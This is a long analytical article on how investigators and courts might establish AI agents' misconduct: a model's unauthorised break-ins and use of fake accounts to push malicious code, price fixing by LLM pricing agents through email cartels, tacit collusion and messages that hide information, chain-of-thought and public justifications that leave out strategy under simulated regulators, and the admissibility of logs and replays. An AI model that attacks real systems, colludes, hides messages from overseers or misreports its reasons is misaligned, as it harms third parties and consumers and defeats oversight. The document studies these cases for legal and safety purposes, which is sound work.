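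Another incident provides a partly independent check. The UK AI Security Institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, according to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute deliberately gave the models internet access, so a misconfigured test cannot explain what happened.

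Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August the institute was still unsure how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional test, a more careful position than Anthropic had taken a few days earlier. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues later re-enacted the exercise for the institute, as described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by reasoning, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said this would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even when a model writes that it is in a simulation.

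### Reading the model's activations

All of this evidence comes from what the model wrote or did. Anthropic also looked for information the model held but did not write down.

As a language model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. These numbers help determine the next word. An activation reading is an attempt to translate some of them into words.

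Anthropic used two tools. The template lens compares an activation with the average activation that comes before a particular word in a large collection of text. If the activation resembles the average before "perhaps", the model may be representing uncertainty. A natural language autoencoder produces a paragraph describing what an activation seems to contain.

The template lens found signs of uncertainty at 11.6 per cent of positions in sentences where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, against 8.2 per cent in a matched comparison. The ratio of these rates is about 1.4. Treated as a rough likelihood ratio, it would raise an even chance of hidden doubt to only 59 per cent. More strikingly, the autoencoder's description indicated that something was real at 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly referred to a simulation.

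An autoencoder can confabulate, writing a fluent description of something that isn't there. It may also use words ambiguously. One description called a checkout page from the payments company Stripe real, which might just mean that the page had loaded properly. To interpret the figure of 44 out of 234, an investigator would need to know how often such descriptions appear when a model really is in a simulation, and Anthropic doesn't give that rate.

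Some activation readings described the model as building a justification for continuing. Anthropic points out that these readings may only summarise the text, since the model was then writing an argument that its environment was simulated. It calls them inconclusive on their own and only weak evidence that the model's statements differed from its internal state. Even an accurate reading would show only that the network held some information, not that the model believed it. At present, a court should treat activation readings as a reason to run further tests, not as proof of knowledge.

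### What a court might have concluded

Suppose a court judged Mythos 5 as if it were a person charged with breaking into the security company's database. The *Model Penal Code* treats someone who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists as knowing it, unless he actually believes it does not exist. A sincere belief that the system was simulated, however unreasonable, would therefore defeat a charge that required knowing it was real. The belief would also defeat a charge of recklessness if it left Mythos 5 unaware of any substantial risk that the system was real.

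In July a court would probably have accepted that Mythos 5 did not know its actions were real. Its chain of thought repeatedly described its situation as a simulation, and its developer vouched for that explanation. A prosecutor could still have cited the "NOT okay" passage as evidence of recklessness, but the defence would have replied that the model considered the danger and honestly ruled it out.

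The September evidence does not prove knowledge either. The model gave up its original route when Anthropic told it plainly that the host was real, which would be odd if it had known that all along. The case for recklessness is much stronger, because in the replays Mythos 5 often recognised that the target might be real and went ahead anyway. But the replays show only a tendency, and by the time Mythos 5 used the stolen credentials, a paused copy almost always denied any risk. A civil court might well find recklessness, since it needs only to think it more likely than not, but a criminal court would have good reason to doubt it.

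Anthropic also uses "recklessness" more broadly than the law does. In replays, Opus 4.7 questioned only 1.5 per cent of the time whether it was authorised, and under the Code, failing to do so would be negligence at most.

These findings change where an investigator should look, although none of them establishes what anyone at Anthropic knew. The July explanation points to whoever configured and checked the test environment, and the September assessment also points to a decision made during training. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 with exercises that rewarded it for accepting a legitimate obstacle, and another without them. It released the version without the exercises, which employees found more usable, although it did slightly worse on alignment tests. The company now calls removing the exercises a mistake. A claimant could use this to argue negligence, but the difference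 in scores was within normal variation, so it would be hard to show that anyone consciously disregarded a serious risk.

### Who did the analysis

Anthropic investigated its own models and used AI models to grade much of the evidence, without checking every grade by hand. It had an interest in the July explanation, because a company that sells models would rather report that a test was misconfigured than that its model misbehaved. It had also published within a week of finding the incidents, and it attributes the weak analysis partly to that haste.

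The September assessment is more credible where it counts against the company than where it reassures. Its claims that such conduct is unlikely in ordinary use and that newer models behave better because of improved training especially need checking. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of training or because they recognised that they were being tested. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check part of its analysis.

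Anthropic has also signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and the two organisations can extend it. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published any findings on these incidents.

Good access does not guarantee a full public report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, omits most of the evidence METR found most informative because the company redacted it. But the planned investigation has already led Anthropic to discover a fourth incident. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, the company found a set that its July search had missed. These transcripts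 showed that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's system in January.

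## Proving price fixing when no one exchanged a message

When OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other companies' systems, nobody disputed that the access was unauthorised, and investigators argued mainly about why the models did it. In price fixing, even the conduct can be ambiguous. Two shops that charge the same high price have broken the law if they agreed on it, but not if each only looked at the other's prices and decided alone. Enforcers have often proved agreements with messages like those the currency traders left in their chat room. If AI agents set the prices, there may be no such messages, and there may have been no agreement either.

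### Why matching a rival's price is usually lawful

The Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Hovenkamp, an American antitrust scholar, explains in his newsletter that each of these words requires an agreement between at least two independent actors. EU and British law also cover "concerted practices", in which firms stop short of an agreement but knowingly cooperate instead of competing. A company that tells a competitor its planned prices may be taking part in a concerted practice even if the competitor promises nothing. But neither American nor European law forbids a company from watching its rivals' public prices and responding to them.

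Companies can reach a cartel's prices that way. Neves and Bussmann, in *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, use a simulated market that can show how. Two firms make similar products at a cost of 2 per unit, and each sells

q = 1,400 − 200 × (its own price) + 100 × (its rival's price).

At the competitive price of 6, neither firm can gain by changing its price alone, and each earns 3,200 per period. At 8, the price a cartel would choose, each earns 3,600. A firm that cuts its price to 6.50 earns 4,050 per period for as long as its rival stays at 8. But if the cut drives both firms back to 6, each earns 400 less per period than it did at 8, and two such periods outweigh one period's gain of 450. If both firms expect this, they may both stay at 8 without ever having communicated.

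Rivals can keep prices high without communicating, which economists call tacit collusion. It is generally lawful, even though customers pay as much as they would to a cartel. Sethi's *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* gives two reasons why it is lawful. Matching prices are poor proof of collusion, since rivals often respond to the same changes in the market. Courts also have no good remedy, because they would have to regulate prices themselves or limit the publication of prices, even though published prices help customers.

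American courts therefore look for additional evidence, which lawyers call plus factors. A price rise while demand is falling might be one, since it would usually lose money unless rivals did the same. Others include a sudden change in pricing after competitors met and, as Hovenkamp notes, an exchange of detailed information about prices and output. In a 1993 case about wood pulp, the EU's Court of Justice similarly held that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if nothing else plausibly explains them. With AI agents, an investigator could look for plus factors in the deployer's decisions, such as giving its agent a competitor's confidential data or rewriting the agent's instructions after a trade association meeting.

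### One pricing service for many rivals

In the simplest algorithmic cases, people form a cartel and use software to run it. *AI and collusion* (2026), a guide from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, cites two online poster sellers who agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and used pricing software to keep to the agreement. Replacing the software with an AI agent would change little, because the agreement would still be between people, and the agent's instructions might well record it.

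Cases are harder when competitors all buy recommendations from the same service. RealPage sells American landlords software that recommends rents. According to a 2023 ruling that Hovenkamp quotes, landlords gave RealPage confidential data on prices and supply and agreed to set rents using the pooled data, reasonably believing that their competitors were doing the same. Hovenkamp argues that this went beyond exchanging information because the landlords also agreed to charge what the software recommended. If each landlord makes that promise to RealPage, the landlords can form what lawyers call a hub-and-spoke conspiracy without communicating with one another.

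In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), the Ninth Circuit found no unlawful agreement among hotels that had bought similar pricing software. The hotels followed the software's recommendations most of the time and could let it set their prices automatically, but they were free to reject what it recommended. Hovenkamp considers the Ninth Circuit's decision wrong, but the Supreme Court declined to review it. An investigator therefore needs the contracts, a record of whose data the software used, and the number of times each customer overrode a recommendation.

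EU law may require less evidence. In *Eturas* (2016), the operator of a booking system used by Lithuanian travel agencies sent them a notice that it would cap online discounts. The Court of Justice ruled that courts could presume agencies aware of the notice had joined in, unless they had publicly distanced themselves from it or reported it. An investigator might need only the notice and proof that an agency had read it.

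Even in the RealPage litigation, some of the most useful evidence came from people. When asked about the software's role in a 14.5 per cent rent increase in Nashville, a RealPage executive answered, "I think it's driving it, quite honestly," according to Sethi. The Justice Department also alleged that the property manager Willow Bridge and other landlords had discussed rents, pricing strategies and the software's settings with one another. Willow Bridge settled in July 2026 and accepted limits on exchanging pricing information.

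RealPage itself has settled with the Justice Department. In its commentary *When the Gatekeeper Picks the Agent, Competition Breaks Before It Begins*, the law firm FBT Gibbons infers that the department will act against software that combines competitors' confidential data, continuous feedback and features that hold prices up, even without proof that anyone "shook hands". Courts don't have to adopt the department's position.

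By early November, a federal court had approved settlements of nearly $360 million in the renters' class actions (Strupp 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). A group of states argues that the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage does not end their own claims (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). The judge has cancelled the March 2027 date for the District of Columbia's jury trial (Law360, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*). Because so many defendants have settled, the litigation has produced little precedent.

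### California's AB 325

California amended its antitrust law with AB 325, which took effect in January 2026. The statute defines a common pricing algorithm as a method used by at least two parties that relies on competitors' data to influence prices. It prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing anyone to adopt the price the algorithm recommends. A case already brought under the statute concerns software that uses data from competing petrol stations to recommend fuel prices and can send new prices straight to the pumps.

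Hovenkamp believes the ban on coercion would have reversed the result in *Gibson*. That seems doubtful on the facts he gives, because nobody required the hotels to accept a recommendation.

AB 325's rule on pleading may matter more to investigators. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), federal courts have dismissed complaints that allege only parallel prices and a bare claim of conspiracy before the plaintiff can demand the defendants' internal records. With AI agents, those records include the instructions and transcripts that might reveal an agreement. Under AB 325, a complaint must still make a conspiracy plausible, but it does not have to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. Businesses object that a company that set its prices alone could settle just to avoid an expensive search of its records. This risk is real, but a judge could reduce it by ordering the company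 to hand over the agent's instructions and message logs first.

### Agents that email their competitors

Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School worked with Andon Labs, the company that created Vending-Bench, to see how AI agents run a business when their only goal is profit. Harvard's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* reports that 20 commercially available models each ran a simulated vending machine business, starting with $500 and a small stock of snacks and drinks. The researchers didn't tell the agents to break the law or to obey it. In some experiments, four agents competed in the same market and could email one another.

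Some agents used email to fix prices. Three of them formed a cartel called the Bay Street Triumvirate, which broke up when one member found another undercutting the agreed prices and called it a "declaration of war". Claude Opus 5 also broke truces in a later simulation, according to TechRepublic. Under American law, human competitors commit the offence by agreeing to fix prices, even if they then break the agreement.

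Soltes observes that the agents' reasoning logs can resemble evidence of *mens rea*. An investigator would hardly need the logs to prove the agreement, though, because the emails contain its terms and the later prices show whether the agents carried it out. It is harder to decide whether an agreement between agents counts as one between their deployers. Hovenkamp writes that algorithmic collusion requires human participation, and that liability depends on what the humans agreed to do. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors are less favourable to deployers. Under them, a company cannot escape liability by arguing that an algorithm set its prices, since the algorithm remains under its control much as an employee does.

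The deployer's choice of tools is also evidence. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* reports that sellers in simulated auctions colluded more when they could message one another directly. A company that lets its pricing agent email competitors therefore creates an avoidable risk. An investigator should ask who gave the agent an email account and whether anyone read the messages. She should also compare harmless-looking messages with the price changes that follow, because agents may hide information in them. The CMA cites an experiment in which agents learned to do this in a message about the weather.

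### Agents that only watch prices

The hardest cases involve agents that can see one another's prices but cannot communicate. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested such agents in a simulated market with two firms. A separate agent running OpenAI's GPT-4 set each firm's prices. In each of 300 periods, the agent saw its costs, the last 100 periods of both firms' prices, and its own sales and profits. It also saw the plans and insights it had written for itself in the previous period. Nobody told the agents to collude, or that their competitor was a machine.

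The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. Both made long-run profit the top priority and told the agent to explore different strategies. One also told it not to take actions that "undermine profitability", while the other reminded it that pricing below a competitor usually sells more of the product. With a unit cost of 1, the competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.92. Agents reminded about undercutting still charged an average of 1.69 over the last 50 periods. Those told not to undermine profitability charged substantially more, sometimes above the monopoly price, and earned close to the highest possible joint profit.

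Fish and colleagues tried to lower prices by telling agents to prefer profits now to profits later, but the average price hardly moved, from 1.689 to 1.685. In theory, the instruction should have made the agents care less about future retaliation and so undercut more, but their plans mentioned price wars more often. In February 2026, the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the instructions that had produced the highest prices. The average price was 1.79, about 22 per cent above the competitive price.

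An investigator will therefore learn little from searching a prompt for the word "collude," but could learn much more from the company's tests of different prompts. If the company tried several wordings and kept the one that produced the highest prices, its records might show that it knew the wording raised prices, even if nobody understood why.

A shopkeeper who asks the model for reassurance is also in a weak position. The researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude, and it answered that it wouldn't. They also quote Daniel Glad, a senior official in the Justice Department's criminal antitrust programme, who said in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

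### Whether the agents' reasons explain their prices

Fish and colleagues also tested whether the agents' written plans affected their prices. Of the 88,419 sentences in the plans, only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. The researchers rewound each run to various points in periods 2 to 13, replaced one agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and erased its insights. Across 3,024 tests, the agent's next price was on average 0.039 higher than in the original run. When they inserted a plan to undercut the competitor instead, the price was 0.038 lower.

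These results are good evidence that the plans influenced prices in the direction a reader would expect. But the effect is small compared with the 0.45 gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, and part of the effect may come from erasing the insights. Because the phrase is rare, a keyword search would probably miss most of what kept prices high.

*Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compared nine models' reasoning with their pricing. Lee and Park scored profits from 0 at the competitive level to 1 at the monopoly level. In the two-firm market, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.98, and its chain of thought openly described cooperation. GPT-5 scored 0.56, and its reasoning identified the factors that predicted its prices more accurately than any other model's did. Lee and Park found no significant relationship between how accurately a model's reasoning identified these factors and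 how much it colluded. They concluded that reading the chain of thought cannot be a safeguard by itself.

The result is less discouraging than it sounds, because someone reading Sonnet's chain of thought would have noticed the cooperation. But that may not prove illegal price fixing. An agent that accurately writes "I will keep my price high as long as my rival does" has described tacit collusion, which is usually lawful.

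A company may also hold several explanations of the same price. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, a paper for the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, Anto and Vazquez had three models set prices in a two-firm market with a simulated regulator. The regulator either only logged prices, asked the agent to revise them once, or vetoed them. They compared the agent's private notes, its public justification, and a structured flag that required it to disclose its own conduct. In some cases the public justification left out strategy that appeared in the notes. In others, even the notes did not make the strategy clear. The flag was the most informative, but none of the three was reliable alone.

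An investigator should therefore request all three and compare them. If an agent's notes describe staying just below the level that triggers a veto, but its public justification mentions only costs, the company should have to explain which account its managers read. The investigator should not treat an unchecked disclosure flag as evidence of innocence, because the agent filled it in.

### Forcing a price cut to look for retaliation

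In 2018 the economist Joseph Harrington proposed prohibiting pricing algorithms that reward competitors for high prices and punish them for low ones. Enforcers could then act against algorithms that collude without communicating, because they would no longer need to prove an agreement. An investigator can examine an algorithm's code or test its response to a price cut, but can't directly observe how a manager would decide to respond.

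Tran and Yu (2026) built such a test for language models in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*. They copy a running market, force one agent in the copy to cut its price for a single period, and compare its rival's behavior in the two markets. If both agents charge 1.81 and one is forced down to 1.63, a rival that also drops to 1.63 has matched the whole cut. Both markets use the same random seeds, which removes much of the chance variation.

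Forcing one firm to cut its price can distinguish between markets that look identical from outside. Tran and Yu trained small models against different opponents, then paired each trained model with a copy of itself. One model had trained against an opponent that copied its last price, and another against one that frequently undercut it. Both resulting pairs charged about twice their costs and earned roughly 1.5 times the competitive profit. When the researchers forced one firm in each pair to cut its price by 10 per cent, the rival in one pair did nothing, so the cut was profitable. In the other pair, the rival matched the cut in full, and the firm that cut its price lost money. Only the pair that matched the cut was enforcing its high price, and even there, a cut of up to 5 per cent would have been profitable. Of nine models trained in this way, four enforced the price.

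The same method casts doubt on a common statistical argument for collusion. Fish and colleagues found that their agents' prices tended to follow the competitor's previous price, which they interpret as consistent with rewards and punishments. But Tran and Yu got a similar pattern from a model in which firms consider only the current period's profit. These firms have no reason to punish anyone, but in that market they would still match 29 to 44 per cent of a competitor's price cut because it has taken some of their customers. A price response suggests collusion only if it exceeds that baseline.

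Written threats were also unreliable evidence of how the models priced. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 per cent of its responses and matched price cuts in full, but only two of its eight sessions reached cartel-like prices. Other models wrote about price wars in up to 16 per cent of responses but never retaliated.

A company might reasonably object that competitive shops match each other's price cuts, and that a ban on retaliation would discourage them from lowering prices. False alarms could also be common. Suppose one pricing agent in 20 punishes price cuts, and a test catches 90 per cent of those but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest. Among 1,000 agents, it would correctly flag 45 and wrongly flag 95, so about two thirds of the companies it flagged would have been pricing independently. An enforcer could use a positive result as a reason to request records, but would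 need stronger evidence to impose a fine. Under current law, even a correct result would show only how the agent responds to competitors, not that its deployer agreed to anything.

### Simulating the market

Tran and Yu's test requires a copy of the market, which an outside investigator will rarely have. Neves and Bussmann, who work on a data project at Brazil's competition authority, suggest that enforcers build simulated markets to learn which conditions make collusion likely. They ran Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Sabiá-3, a Brazilian model, in English and Portuguese. In some versions the agents had personas, and in others they could also discuss strategy. Prices settled above the competitive level even when the agents could not communicate, and the language affected the results. When the agents could talk, some raised concerns about collusion.

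Such simulations can help enforcers choose which markets to examine. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that prices rose by 22 per cent with two language-model agents, 36 per cent with three, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. Language-model agents also failed to collude with agents that used an older learning method. These results are a substantial objection to the more alarming predictions, because many real markets have more than five sellers and a mixture of software. An enforcer with limited staff should probably start with markets where two or three sellers use similar agents.

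A general simulation is much weaker evidence against a particular company. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) describes how the same model can price competitively in one deployment and not in another. Consumers kept 95 per cent of the gains from trade in some set-ups and 15 per cent in another. To reproduce a company's agent, an investigator would need its prompt, memory and model version, as for any replay, along with the stream of competitors' prices it saw, how often it could change its own price, and a record of every time a person overrode it.

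### Extending the law to tacit collusion

Sethi argues that courts could treat algorithmic tacit collusion as an agreement under the existing Sherman Act. He says courts usually tolerate tacit collusion because it is hard to prove and hard to remedy, but that neither reason applies to software. Experts can test an algorithm, and a court can prohibit its harmful feature without setting prices. Under his proposal, experts would inspect ordinary code for rules that punish competitors. They would run learning systems in a simulated market to see whether the systems settle on rewards and punishments. For a shared pricing service, they would check whether the average price its customers charge rises as more competitors join.

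This argument is strongest for conventional software, where a programmer has written a rule that someone can find and delete. A language model has no such rule, and its behaviour depends on its instructions and the market around it. The remedy is also uncertain, because in Anto and Vazquez's experiment vetoes brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices down to the competitive level, but GPT-5.4 mini's prices stayed above it under every form of oversight. A shared service's average price might also rise because landlords join when demand is growing, so the test would need to compare their buildings with similar ones that didn't use the service.

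Courts have not gone as far as Sethi. In the FTC's case against Amazon over its pricing algorithm, Project Nessie, a judge let the claim proceed but treated the algorithm as conduct by Amazon alone. According to Sethi, the ruling means the FTC must also show anticompetitive intent, so enforcers would again be looking for internal messages.

In Britain, the CMA can open a market investigation and order changes where coordination harms competition, without establishing whether the companies reached an understanding. This can change how companies set prices in future, but it does not lead to fines for past coordination or compensation for customers who overpaid. The CMA also offers rewards of up to £250,000 for information about illegal cartels, and its leniency policy now covers companies that exchanged sensitive information through a shared algorithm. It advises companies that price with language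 models to test differently worded prompts and to consider adding explicit instructions not to collude. Fish and colleagues failed to lower prices by rewording a prompt, which suggests that a company should check whether such an instruction works before relying on it.

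## Getting logs, chains of thought and replays accepted in court

In an American federal court, the judge applies the Federal Rules of Evidence to decide what the jury may see. Suppose prosecutors want to use the transcripts of a hospital's billing agent against the hospital, along with a passage in the agent's chain of thought about raising receipts, and replays in which the agent inflated fewer codes without the instruction to maximise receipts. The hospital's lawyers can object to each on different grounds.

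### Showing that a log is genuine

Under Rule 901, the party offering an item must produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party says it is. An engineer could testify that the software wrote the log automatically during the run. Under Rule 902, a qualified person can certify in writing, instead of testifying, that an electronic process produced the record or, usually after comparing hashes, that a copy matches the original.

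The standard for authentication is low, and meeting it proves little about whether a record's contents are true. The transcripts in which OpenAI's agents falsified tool results would still be authentic. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the panel of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal rules, points out that a party can still object that information certified under Rule 902(13) is unreliable.

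Rule 901(b)(9) blurs the distinction between authentication and reliability, because it lets a party authenticate a system's output by showing that the system "produces an accurate result". *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* reports that a memo by the committee's reporter criticised this wording for conflating the two, but cautioned that repealing it could make simple machine records harder to authenticate. A careful prosecutor would describe the exhibit as "the text the model generated during this run", which is much easier to prove than "the agent's reasons".

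The hospital might instead allege that somebody used AI to forge the transcript. Under the committee's working draft of a rule on deepfakes, Rule 901(c), the hospital would first need some evidence of forgery. Prosecutors would then have to show that the transcript was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than usual. The committee is holding the draft in reserve, partly because only 15 judges in a survey reported having dealt with the problem. The draft would need some adjustment for agents, because generative AI also writes their genuine transcripts.

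### Whether a chain of thought is hearsay

Hearsay is an out-of-court statement that a party offers as evidence that the statement is true. Courts exclude it unless an exception applies, mainly because nobody can cross-examine the person who made it. The federal rules define a statement as something a *person* asserts, which leaves out most machine output.

Roth's *Machine Testimony* (2017) opens with the case of Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado, whom border officers arrested in a remote area and charged with illegally re-entering the United States. He said he had been on the Mexican side. An officer had entered the coordinates from her GPS device into Google Earth, which placed a labelled pin north of the border. The Ninth Circuit accepted that the pin made a clear assertion and would have been "classic hearsay" if a person had placed it. Because a program had placed it, the court treated the issue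 as authentication rather than hearsay.

By the same reasoning, a chain of thought is probably not hearsay. But a transcript also contains people's words, and prosecutors can use the same passage for several purposes. Roth distinguishes machine output that depends on the machine's credibility from output that only relays what a person said, or that a party offers for a purpose other than its truth. A person wrote the hospital's instruction to maximise receipts, but it is admissible against the hospital as the hospital's own statement. If prosecutors show that a manager read the chain of thought, they can use it to prove that she had been warned, whether or not it was accurate. The model's credibility matters only when they ask the jury to accept the text as the true reason for the bill.

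The definition of hearsay does not cover a chain of thought, because no person wrote it. That rule suits a GPS pin better, since an expert can check the pin against a known location. A chain of thought appears to give the model's own motives, which is the kind of assertion lawyers most want to test by cross-examination. Experiments have also shown that these accounts are often incomplete.

This could help companies as much as prosecutors. If the hospital offered a billing clerk's memo explaining why she chose a code, it would face a hearsay objection and need an exception. It could offer the agent's explanation, "The note describes a long consultation", without facing that objection, even though a model can produce such an explanation regardless of what caused the act.

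Roth proposes giving the other side access to the machine before trial, rather than a hearsay rule for machines. The other side could then try different inputs, much as lawyers put hypothetical questions to a human expert. A counterfactual replay does almost exactly this. In a later essay, *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law*, Roth groups machine output with information from animals and from absent human speakers, since cross-examination cannot expose the flaws in any of them. The comparison with animals is useful because a drug dog's alert is not a statement, yet a sensible court still wants to know how often the dog is wrong.

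Criminal defendants also have a constitutional right to confront the witnesses against them. Roth argues that a machine can be such a witness, but the more immediate difficulty concerns the people who analyse it. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an expert who told the jury about an absent analyst's findings had violated this right. According to the Advisory Committee, most lower courts that have considered the issue now also bar the expert from relying on such findings. Prosecutors should therefore call the person who ran the replays rather than a colleague who has only read the report.

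### What an expert must show about a replay

Rule 702 governs expert testimony. The party calling the expert must show it is more likely than not that her evidence will help the jury, that it rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and that she applied those methods reliably to the case. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), judges also consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether it has been peer reviewed, its known or potential error rate, the standards that control its use, and how widely specialists accept it.

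An expert who testifies about a replay has sufficient facts if the replay accurately restores the original run. To show that she applied the method reliably, she needs to disclose every edit she tried, including those that had no effect.

The error rate is harder to establish. A confidence interval covers only chance variation between runs, not how often replay identifies the wrong cause, which might happen because an edit changed more than the expert intended. She could measure this with a blind test in which an engineer plants a known cause in each of 40 agents and she tries to identify it by replay. If she got six wrong, her error rate would be 15 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 6 to 30 per cent. A judge might admit a method with that record and let the jury weigh it if the planted causes resembled those in the case.

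Activation readings are much further from meeting this standard, because Anthropic gave no false-alarm rate for the autoencoder it used on Mythos 5. An expert could still use a reading to choose a test, then testify about the results.

In criminal trials, Rule 704(b) bars experts from giving an opinion on whether the *defendant* had the mental state that the crime requires. The expert could explain what the agent's conduct appeared to aim at, but the jury would have to decide what the hospital's manager intended.

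### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 clearly applies when an expert relies on AI, but less clearly when a party offers AI output without an expert, for example through a technician who operated the system but cannot explain it. The Advisory Committee drafted Rule 707 to cover such cases. The version it published in August 2025 would have admitted this "machine-generated evidence" only if it met Rule 702's reliability standards.

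The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to its *Meeting Agenda* (2026). Supporters, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, said parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. They were responding to those who saw no problem yet. In Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, litigators warned that judges were accepting this evidence at face value.

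The most common criticism was that the rule was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objected that, taken literally, "machine-generated evidence" covers a computer printout. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, also called the rule overly broad, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Roth suggested replacing "machine-generated evidence" with "computer-generated conclusions." LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that other critics feared many side disputes. Commenters also disagreed about whether a party should always have to call an expert to establish that the AI was reliable.

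In May 2026 the committee produced a narrower draft. It covers a "product of artificial intelligence" that a party offers without an expert witness, if Rule 702 would apply to the same evidence from a human. The party must show that the output:

- will help the judge or jury
- is based on sufficient facts or data
- comes from reliable principles and methods
- reflects a reliable application of them to the case

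The party would normally need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. In "exceptional circumstances" the court could accept other proof, such as validation tests showing a low error rate. The party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice. Under the accompanying note, judges are to consider whether anyone independent has evaluated the system, what records it keeps and deletes, and whether someone can reproduce its output.

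The draft is not law. The committee decided not to publish it for comment, and its parent body took no action in June. The committee scheduled a conference with technical experts for 15 October. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

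Even if adopted, Rule 707 might not cover all the AI evidence offered in agent cases. It would apply if prosecutors, without calling an expert, offered an AI reviewer's finding that 400 bills were inflated. It would probably also apply if the hospital used the agent's notes to prove that a consultation justified the higher code, since a human would need medical or coding expertise to give that opinion. But a person who explains why she did something is not giving expert testimony, so a chain of thought offered as the agent's own account of its reasons might fall outside both the hearsay rule and Rule 707.

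### A text that sounds like a confession

Rule 403 would then be the main safeguard. It lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice or of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof. Jurors who read "I should choose the code that brings in more" in a chain of thought may treat it as a confession, first by the agent and then by the hospital, even though nobody at the hospital wrote or read it.

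Excluding the text altogether would often go too far, since it can be the best guide to what the agent was doing. The judge could instead exclude a passage that has no matching action, or admit it only to show what a particular reader knew. A prosecutor could also mislead by quoting selectively, such as by quoting Mythos 5's "NOT okay" remark but leaving out its later conclusion that it was in a simulation. Rule 106 lets the other side introduce the rest of a document when fairness requires it.

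Judges can also instruct jurors about how to use the evidence. The note to the draft Rule 707 suggests telling them that machine-generated evidence can be wrong and that they should not assume it is reliable just because a machine produced it. Jurors may also mistakenly read a chain of thought as they would read a person's diary. A judge could tell them that a program generated the text, that it may omit or misstate what caused the act, and that it does not show what anyone at the hospital knew unless the jurors find that someone there read it.

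Jurors may find such an instruction hard to follow once they have read a vivid passage, and a demonstration would probably help more. An expert could show them 20 replays of the same claim in which the agent filed the same inflated code but gave different reasons. She could also show that the agent kept citing the treatment notes after she had removed the cited detail from them. Roth also suggests considering corroboration requirements. For example, a court could require other evidence, such as tool calls or replays, before a jury could rely on the chain of thought to find a motive.

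### Trade secrets

Developers will object that weights, raw chains of thought and training records are trade secrets. In civil cases, a company usually still has to disclose such material, but with restrictions on how it is shared. Under Rule 26(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can issue a protective order that limits access to named lawyers and experts. An expert could run replays on the developer's computers and take away only the results. A judge could read the original wording of a passage under seal even if the public version had to paraphrase it.

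Judges can also appoint a neutral expert under Rule 706. This would suit a case where the developer does not want an expert who also works for competitors to see the model's weights. A neutral expert can still make mistakes, so both sides need to question her. At a minimum, a developer that relies on its own replays should let the opposing expert repeat them, because otherwise only the developer could find errors that help its case.

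### Privilege

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer for legal advice. The work-product doctrine protects material that a party or its representatives prepare for litigation. In February 2026, federal judge Jed Rakoff considered whether either covered the conversations that Bradley Heppner, a criminal defendant, had with Claude. After receiving a grand jury subpoena, Heppner had created about 31 documents recording these conversations, which FBI agents later seized, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New York court finds that client chats with Claude are not privileged* (2026).

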